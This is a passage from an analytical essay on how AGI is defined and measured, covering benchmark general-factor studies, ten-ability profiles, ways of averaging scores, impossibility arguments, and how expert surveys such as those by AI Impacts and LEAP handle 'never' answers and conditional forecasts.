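Factors other than a single ability could also explain that figure. Newer models tend to be better at everything, just as older children tend to be taller and know more words than younger ones, although height and vocabulary don't come from a common ability. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the figure fell to 77%. Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and companies deliberately improve their models' scores on well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, whom Krakauer cites, had earlier found a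 figure of about 66% across 591 models and concluded that the tests measured achievement, not intelligence.

The pattern may also be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. The last group includes "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish a trend, and when he pooled models from all the periods, the general factor still accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

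Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rose together, as did those for simpler mathematics and coding, but most other pairs moved in opposite directions. He takes this as evidence that models specialise beneath their general ability. The pattern is partly a result of the arithmetic, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor. Each model's remainders must therefore add up to roughly zero, and a high one on one test forces low ones elsewhere. Five such remainders with equal variation would have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24, so which pairs still rise together is more informative than the negative average.

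Even a very strong general factor wouldn't establish that AGI exists. The factor is a statistical summary, and psychologists disagree about whether any single mental capacity causes it in people. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. The factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how capable they are, so a group of very weak models could have a strong general factor. In Krakauer's data, the factor weakened as the models improved.

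### The case for testing separate abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a profile of ten abilities, so their definition doesn't require a single underlying ability. They take the ten from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of research on how people's test scores cluster. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues test the abilities separately because a strength in one can hide a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier conversations each time it answers. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up weeks of context. A model that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet instead. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look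 more general than it is.

However, a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a long list of digits is hard for people and shows something about their working memory, but any computer can store the list. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of testing people can't establish that the adapted tests mean the same thing for AI. So the ten-ability score can be a clear standard without being evidence that machines have ten corresponding abilities.

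### General relative to which tasks

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, denies that even people have general intelligence. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he thinks the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which only appears general. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". In The Decoder's later summary, Hassabis argues that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can be extremely general without being able to do everything.

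Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical version of the argument that generality is relative. On this account, nobody can say whether a system is AGI without specifying the tasks, how much weight each has, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. One of the requirements, breadth, is:

P<sub>τ∼μ</sub>(Π(τ) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn according to the weights μ, Π(τ) is the system's performance on it, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. Suppose a system passes every office task and fails every plumbing task, and the definition allows it to fail 5% of tasks. It meets the requirement if plumbing makes up 4% of the tasks, but not if plumbing makes up 10%. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without such details is "not false but undefined".

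One reply is to fix a broad set of tasks and require a pass on every one. The weights then make no difference, and one of Majumdar's own theorems shows why. For a finite set of tasks, the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce equals the lowest score on any single task:

min<sub>μ</sub> E<sub>τ∼μ</sub>[Π(τ)] = min<sub>j</sub> Π(τ<sub>j</sub>)

If a system's lowest score on any task is 0.9, its weighted average can't fall below 0.9, whatever the weights. Whether it counts as AGI still depends on which tasks are on the list, but many useful words depend on such details. For example, whether a substance is poisonous depends on the dose and on who swallows it, but doctors can still warn people about arsenic.

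Majumdar also argues that tiny changes in the task weights can stop a system from being AGI. But the proof only works for changes larger than δ, the share of failures allowed. If a system fails 2% of tasks by weight and the definition allows 5%, shifting less than three percentage points of weight can't disqualify it. Tiny changes can disqualify only a system that is already at the limit.

Majumdar also argues from a result about learning known as "no free lunch". All learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is given the same weight, so none is general in an absolute sense. But most of these problems have no pattern to learn, like predicting the next toss of a fair coin, and people can't solve them either. The result rules out universal intelligence, which Hassabis distinguishes from general intelligence, but not a machine that can learn what people can learn.

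But if the tasks are fixed, developers can prepare for them. Chollet argues that a benchmark score measures skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills at tasks it wasn't prepared for. His ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to memorise. Aguilera Briones notes the objection that such puzzles may measure only how good a system is at that type of puzzle.

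One compromise is to fix the kinds of task in advance but not the individual questions, which gives examiners a broad, settled standard without revealing the test. Chollet's competition keeps some puzzles private. Hendrycks and colleagues specify what a system must be able to do, and recommend rewording questions in case a company has trained its model on them.

### How to average the same scores

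Even when people agree on the tasks and the results, they may combine them differently. These are the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave, as percentages of the marks available for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
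| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Ordinary average** | **27** | **57** |

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires competence in every ability, and uses a family of averages that penalise uneven scores:

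M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub> are the scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores more. A system that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 on all three.

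Fourati's final score is the average of M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 by this method, compared with 58 on the ordinary average (a point above the published total), and GPT-4 scores 7, compared with 27. A reader might conclude that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI from the ordinary average, but less than a quarter of the way from Fourati's score. Fourati's stricter method also makes recent progress look faster, because GPT-5's score is more than three times GPT-4's, compared with about twice on the ordinary average.

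The stricter averages don't handle zeros well. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which should make its geometric mean zero whatever its other scores. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16. Replacing the zero with 1% would give about 39, although a system that scored 1% on memory would hardly differ noticeably from one that scored zero. Raising the memory score to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean to about 55.

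To support the new measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on a version of Chollet's puzzles, where two settings of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's score of 7 is likewise close to its 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark. But percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and with harder puzzles a different score would have matched. The argument about memory is a better reason to use a strict average.

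The choice of average doesn't affect what counts as AGI if the threshold is 100%, because a system can average 100% by any of these methods only if it scores 100% on every ability. The choice matters when people set a lower threshold or use the score to judge how close AGI is. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a single total can mislead, and recommend publishing the scores for each ability with it.

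### Drawing up a class

If the systems people call AGI have no single property in common, people can still choose where to draw a boundary. Mill advised looking for features shared by most of the things people call by a name, and preferring the features with the most important consequences. For AGI, this means asking which differences between systems matter to the people who use the term.

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" replaced the single boundary with a grid that rates performance separately from generality, so a system could be excellent at one narrow task or mediocre at many. The performance levels are "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman", and "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The paper placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI" and described "Competent AGI" as closest to what most people had meant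 by AGI. It treated autonomy separately, since people can use a very capable system as a tool.

The grid lets people say that one system is more general than another without deciding whether either is AGI. It still requires a set of tasks and a group of people to compare systems with. Aguilera Briones points out that the paper described what good benchmarks would need but did not supply a complete set of tests. Anyone deciding whether a contract's AGI clause applies also has to pick a level.

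The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that there is no capability threshold at which AI suddenly transforms the economy, because companies must first build products, change how people work and deal with regulation, which takes years. If they are right, crossing a line on a capability test has no special consequences, and Mill's advice gives no reason to draw the line there. The best reply is that a threshold could matter before most companies adopt the technology, since a system that could do AI research without help could speed up the development of better systems within a single laboratory. But that is a reason to name systems that can do AI research, which need not be AGI.

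Hendrycks and colleagues already use separate names of this kind. Alongside AGI they define "Recursive AI", which can do all the work of creating better AI, "Replacement AI", which does almost every task better and more cheaply than people, and "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce a dangerous new pathogen. They note that some of these could arrive before AGI. A health ministry has reason to prepare for Pandemic AI even if the system can't remember earlier conversations.

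*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing AGI as a goal with a different class of AI, one that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do useful things that people can't. This proposal gives up the idea that people are fully general, and shifts attention from what a system can do now to what it can learn. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, so the new term depends on a choice of tasks just as "AGI" does.

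The best boundary also depends on what people want the word for. Aguilera Briones observes that a definition meant to trigger safety measures should err towards false alarms, while one meant to settle a public claim shouldn't. Forecasters need something they can measure over time. A single definition is unlikely to be best for all these purposes.

### Nothing fits, many things fit, or the description is incoherent

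People who deny that there is such a thing as AGI may have very different complaints.

| Complaint | What it means | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fits | The description makes sense, but no system satisfies it | No current model gets full marks on all ten abilities | A better system |
| Many things fit | Different kinds of system have an equal claim to the name | Clerk and Scholar | Separate names, or a decision between them |
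| The description is incoherent | It contradicts itself | A computer program that can solve every problem | A different description |

LeCun and Hassabis illustrate the difference. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, so he thinks no system fits the term yet. LeCun objects to the concept itself, so a better system wouldn't resolve his objection.

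If LeCun is right that human intelligence isn't really general, then "general" is a poor name for human-level ability, much as "guinea pig" is a poor name for a South American rodent. But his argument doesn't show that the usual descriptions of AGI contradict themselves. One can drop the name and still ask whether a machine will match people across most cognitive tasks.

Some descriptions do contradict themselves. Majumdar considers the idea that AGI could solve any problem. One such problem is determining, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, a programmer could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. This rules out a universal problem solver,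 but a definition under which AGI only has to match people doesn't require one.

Majumdar also uses a related result to argue that no computer program could reliably certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This limits what people could prove by inspecting a system's code, but an examiner could still run a system on a finite list of tasks with a time limit. A system could also be AGI even if nobody could prove it.

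### Arguments that nobody can build it

The strongest form of the view that nothing fits the term "AGI" is that AGI is impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will have human-level intelligence. They hold that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

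The best reply is that a machine doesn't have to model a brain to match what a person can do. Chess programs beat world champions without simulating their brains. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, while conversation and work keep producing situations nobody foresaw. The dispute is then about whether machines can cope with such situations. People can partly test this, and a proof that nobody can model the brain wouldn't settle it.

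In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that producing human-like AI by learning from data would take more time and computing power than anyone could ever have. They imagine an engineer who must use examples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that a practical method guaranteed to succeed at this would also solve problems that computer scientists generally believe no fast method can solve.

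This proof concerns a method that must work for any pattern of behaviour. Human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the worst case. Finding the best route through a list of cities is also intractable in general, yet delivery companies find good routes in practice. To rule out human-level AI, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. The argument also does not rule out AI that matches people's results without behaving like them.

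Other arguments apply to only one method of building AGI. Bui (2025) claims in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that AGI can't emerge from current kinds of neural network, however large, because they lack the structure that real understanding requires. The paper also outlines what a machine would need instead. Even if the claim about neural networks is correct, it doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

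### Arguments that it is already here

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI has general intelligence. They assume, as they think Turing would have, that people have it, and set aside the view that nobody does. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

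They don't rely on a single test. A University of California article by Johnson describes their three levels of evidence:

- The Turing-test level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judge that leading language models already meet the first two. They argue that a machine can have human-level intelligence without making a revolutionary discovery, since very few people make one. They also argue that many familiar features of human thought aren't essential to intelligence, and criticise sceptics who raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

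The best reply is that we can't infer a machine's other abilities from its best results. When a student wins a mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that she can also remember a conversation from last week, because these abilities usually go together in people. They may not in a machine. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Chen and colleagues can respond that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. That is a good reason not to make memory essential to intelligence, but an employer or a regulator may care about the missing ability whatever the system is called.

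Critics can also object that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. Psychologists infer what produces human intelligence from behaviour because they don't fully understand it, whereas engineers designed language models to predict text. On this view, similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar capacity. The objection counts against the claim that a model thinks as people do, but much less against a definition that considers only results, such as OpenAI's.

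The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Many people use "AGI" for something more specific than an artificial system with general intelligence, though that is what the words seem to mean. A reader could agree with Chen and colleagues that a chatbot has general intelligence, but deny that it is autonomous enough to be AGI under OpenAI's charter, because it needs a person to check its work.

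## Expert surveys and the answer "never"

Researchers who survey experts about human-level AI usually ask when it will arrive, but some of the experts think it never will. The researchers have to decide how those experts can answer "never" on the form and how to count those answers. Both decisions can change the published result.

### A "never" box beside each probability

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, mostly AI researchers and philosophers, and 170 replied. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because people associated it with particular groups and opinions. They used "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead, meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what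 year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI exists. For each probability, respondents could pick a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

| Probability that HLMI exists | Median year | Mean year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 people (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 people (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 people (16.5%) |

Someone who ticked "never" in the 90% row meant that the probability of HLMI existing will never reach 90%, and may still have thought it 80% likely. Only a tick in the 10% row comes close to predicting that HLMI will never exist. Assuming that everyone else gave a year, the ticks suggest that about 4% of respondents put the chance of HLMI ever existing below one half, another 12% put it between 50% and 90%, and the remaining 83% or so put it at 90% or more.

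Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the medians and means. This hardly affects the 50% row, but it matters more for the 90% row, where one person in six answered "never". If "never" counts as later than any year, the median for all 170 people falls about 60% of the way through the 142 who gave a year, rather than halfway. So 2075 is the median only among people who gave a year. The means can't be adjusted in a similar way, because "never" can't be averaged with dates.

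Answers to another question suggest that the "never" boxes did not capture all of the respondents' doubt. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven people ticked "never" in the 50% row, so most of the 30 must have given a year by which they thought HLMI was at least as likely as not. Perhaps they took "no method" to mean that no single method would be enough.

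A "never" box also can't record the views of people who refuse to take the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire" and that even writing one was biased. They had anticipated this objection and, in their invitation, especially urged people who thought the exercise misguided to reply. They also wrote again to 28 people who hadn't answered. Three replied, and the dates they predicted didn't suggest that sceptics had stayed away, but three replies are too few to show much.

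"Never" was far more popular in an earlier poll. At a 2006 conference called AI@50, the organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence demands much more than doing most jobs as well as a typical person does. Participants also had to choose a single answer, so someone who thought success unlikely but possible had no better option than "never".

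### Four answers to choose from

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, also offered "never" as an answer in a one-question survey. The scientific society AAAI sent it to 193 of its fellows in March 2016, and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never".

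That 25% is hard to interpret because people with the same beliefs could choose different answers. Suppose a fellow thinks there is a 25% chance that superintelligence will arrive in 10 to 25 years, a 35% chance that it will take longer, and a 40% chance that it will never arrive. If she looks for the point by which superintelligence is 50% likely, she chooses "more than 25 years". If she instead chooses the most likely of the four answers, she chooses "never", even though she thinks superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive.

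Experts who answered "more than 25 years" also had very different attitudes toward AI's risks. Etzioni presented the results as evidence that most experts don't see AI as much of a threat. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that he had not asked about threats. They also said his main result was predictable from Müller and Bostrom's data, since more than half of those respondents gave dates over 25 years away for only a 50% probability. Russell, who was worried about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

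Etzioni's 25% is about six times the 4.1% who answered "never" to Müller and Bostrom's 50% question. The difference doesn't show that experts had become more sceptical, because superintelligence is a harder target than HLMI, and choosing "never" from a list is different from saying that a probability will never reach 50%.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest of these surveys, and its *FAQ* lists four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group adopted the term HLMI but defined it more strictly to mean that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Müller and Bostrom's machine only has to match a typical person in most professions, so the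 two surveys' dates for "HLMI" refer to different milestones.

Each respondent saw one of two versions of the question. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains both:

- In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents entered the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing.
- In the fixed-years version, they entered the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

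A respondent who thinks HLMI will never exist can enter 0% three times in the fixed-years version. The fixed-probabilities version has three spaces for a number of years and no box for "never", so she has to type the word in a space meant for a number, without knowing how her answer will be handled.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group's forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years and the fixed-years group's in 34. AI Impacts had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the wording caused the difference. Part of the reason may be that people asked to supply a year for 50% assume there is one. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because fixed years also produced systematically later forecasts in the rest of the survey, which included milestones such as folding laundry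 that few people would expect never to happen. The years listed on the form may also have influenced people's answers.

### What happens to "never" in a fitted curve

In the 2022 data, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in the 2023 data with 100,000,000 years. They report that the exact size of the number made no difference. Unlike Müller and Bostrom's method, this keeps sceptics in the results, but it turns a denial that HLMI will arrive into a very late arrival date. If someone wrote "never" for both 50% and 90%, her answers become two different probabilities for the same year.

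The next step makes the assumption explicit. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three pairs. They then averaged the curves. The formula for the probability of arrival within *t* years is:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t/θ</sup> x<sup>k−1</sup> e<sup>−x</sup> dx

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and the constant Γ(k) makes the total area under the function being integrated equal 1. For any k and θ, F(t) approaches 1 as t increases. The method therefore forces the probability of arrival towards 100%, both for each respondent and for the average.

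Suppose a respondent thinks there is only a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist. In the fixed-years version she answers 20% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 37.5% for 40 years, so her probabilities are levelling off towards 40%. A gamma curve always rises towards 100%, and the one that best fits her answers by least squares passes 50% after roughly 80 years, although her own probability never reaches 50%.

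One way to avoid this is to fit p × F(t), where p is the highest probability the curve can reach. In the example, p is 0.4. But p is often hard to estimate from three answers about the next 40 years, so it would be better to ask experts for it directly.

The forcing has little effect on the main HLMI result. In the 2023 wave, the average curve reached 50% in 2047, 24 years away and within the period the questions covered. The forcing matters more for distant dates. For the automation of all occupations, half of the respondents gave probabilities for only the next 50 years, but the curve reached 50% after 93 years, so the later part of the curve for those respondents came from the formula. The curve's approach to 100% does not show that AI researchers are certain HLMI will arrive.

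### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts asked other respondents in the same surveys about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do all the tasks that make up every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI:

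P(full automation by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The answers differed by decades in the opposite direction. The figures below are the years in which the group's average forecast reached 50%. The figures for the 2024 wave, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Wave | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
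|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, which attracted a lot of attention. Within the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast date by five times as much.

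Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before forecasting full automation, respondents made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about the occupation that is hardest to automate is likely to give a later date for all occupations. Other respondents may think that an occupation is more than its tasks, because a head teacher, for example, also has to decide which tasks matter and take responsibility for the results.

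Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would actually replace people, although the questionnaire told them in both versions to consider feasibility, not adoption. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Researchers hurrying through a 15-minute survey could have misread the question in the same way.

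The gap is evidence that respondents are not all predicting the arrival of a single thing called "human-level AI" that they would recognise under either description. If they were, the change of wording should move the date by a few years at most. Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it and extrapolating from the answers. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

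A report that cites a date from these surveys should also give the description of AI that respondents were asked about, since "researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" and "researchers don't expect it until 2098" both summarize the newest wave. The inconsistency doesn't show that HLMI is a confused idea or that it will never exist. People can give inconsistent dates even for an event that is sure to happen, especially if they haven't thought about it much, and only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

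AI Impacts collected the answers for that wave in December 2024, nearly two years before publishing them, and according to Portfolio the delay remains unexplained. Portfolio also reports that 10% of the people invited responded, that the analysis included 1,580 respondents, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

### An 80% chance, and then a date

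The Forecasting Research Institute treats whether AGI will arrive and when as separate questions. Its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the survey wave from April and May 2026.

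LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with how people performed in 2025, so professionals who get better with the help of AI don't raise the standard.

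The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A footnote to the results describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote doesn't mention cost. The main text's definition is the one to quote with the 2050 date.

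### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

The year 2050 is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. To find the probability without that assumption, multiply:

P(by t) = p × F(t | arrival)

Here p is the probability of arrival before 2100, and F(t | arrival) is the probability of arrival by year t if it does arrive before 2100. "Arrival" is short for a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists. With the experts' medians:

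- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional median is the year in which this probability reaches 50%, which happens when F reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between F's values for 2050 and 2065, so if F rises in a straight line between those years, the unconditional median is near 2057. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would put the median about seven years too early and imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, when the forecast gives 40%.

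The correction grows as p falls. The table keeps LEAP's conditional dates and changes only p.

| Probability of arrival before 2100 | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 2050 |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% | About 2057 |
| 60% | 15% | 30% | 45% | After 2065 |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | None before 2100 |

All four rows have the same conditional median, 2050. In the last row, no year before 2100 can be the unconditional median, because F is at most 1, so p × F is at most 40%. If p is the probability of arrival at any time, a value below 50% means there is no unconditional median. For a forecaster with that view, the right answer in Müller and Bostrom's 50% row was "never".

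These figures are only an illustration, since multiplying one median by another doesn't usually give the median of the products. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panellist | Arrival before 2100 | Arrival by 2050, if before 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Carla | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **27%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panel's unconditional forecasts is 27%. Asha is sure that AGI will come but expects it late, while Carla doubts that it will come but thinks it will be soon if it does. To get the panel's actual median forecast, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

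The remaining 20% is also not the probability that AGI will never exist, since an expert who is certain that somebody will build AGI could still answer 80%. The 20% includes arrival after 2100 and the possibility that a system meets the definition but half or more of the panel still deny it, which could easily happen if one occupation remained in dispute.

### "Assume that HLMI will exist"

Some survey questions explicitly assume that the AI they ask about will exist. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume "that such HLMI will at some point exist" and asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%. AI Impacts used nearly the same wording in 2022 to ask about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the median answers for the same periods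 were 10% and 60%.

It is reasonable to ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, because someone who doubts this can still have a view on what would follow if it did. An engineer can likewise say how a bridge would behave in an earthquake she doesn't expect. The question is conditional, like Chalmers's premise that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Because the assumption is explicit, a sceptic can accept it for one question without seeming to believe it.

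Müller and Bostrom conclude that the experts think superintelligence "is likely to come in a few decades". The 75% alone doesn't establish this, because it applies only if HLMI exists. Using the experts' median estimates, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within 30 years is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Cases in which HLMI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows quickly would raise the probability of superintelligence by 2070, perhaps to more than half. The conclusion may therefore be a fair summary, but it also depends on the forecast for HLMI.

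Forecasts of harm need the same care. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents assuming that HLMI would exist gave a median probability of 5% to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. A respondent who gives 5% but thinks HLMI has a 40% chance of existing must put the chance of HLMI leading to such an outcome at 2%.

The same respondents' answers to another question suggest that people may not make this adjustment. Grace and colleagues also asked them, without assuming HLMI, how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% when the question assumed HLMI. One might expect lower answers without that assumption, since HLMI may never arrive. But the answers could also be higher because disempowerment is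 a broader category than extinction, or because AI that falls short of HLMI might also cause a catastrophe.

An openly stated assumption is harder to justify when respondents can't refuse it. The 2023 survey required respondents to answer the question about HLMI's long-run effects before they could continue. That is reasonable for someone who thinks HLMI is possible but unlikely, but if a respondent thinks the description makes no sense, it is like having to say how heavy a round square would be. Such respondents need an option to skip the question, and researchers could learn something from how many people use it.

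"Assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" is a different kind of assumption. It rules out some events that could prevent HLMI, such as a nuclear war, but leaves open whether HLMI will exist. Respondents might disagree about whether a worldwide ban on advanced AI counts as a "major negative disruption", so the researcher should make clear whether someone who expects such a ban can answer "never" for that reason.

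### Asking whether, then when

A survey can let everyone answer by asking for the probability of arrival before asking for a date. After giving a definition of AGI, a researcher could ask:

1. What is the probability that at least one AI system meeting this definition will exist before 1 January 2100? Please answer from 0% to 100%. If you think one already exists, tick "already exists" and skip the next question.
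2. Suppose that the first such system will appear between now and 1 January 2100. By what year would you put the chance that it has appeared at 25%, 50% and 75%? If you answered 0% above, or can't make sense of this supposition, leave this blank.

Some researchers now think that AGI already exists, so surveys need an option for that answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026 among 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of those who answered, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and 3.9% that nobody could build it. The sample is small, but in this group a form that only accepts future years would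 misrepresent more people who think AGI exists than people who think it can't be built.

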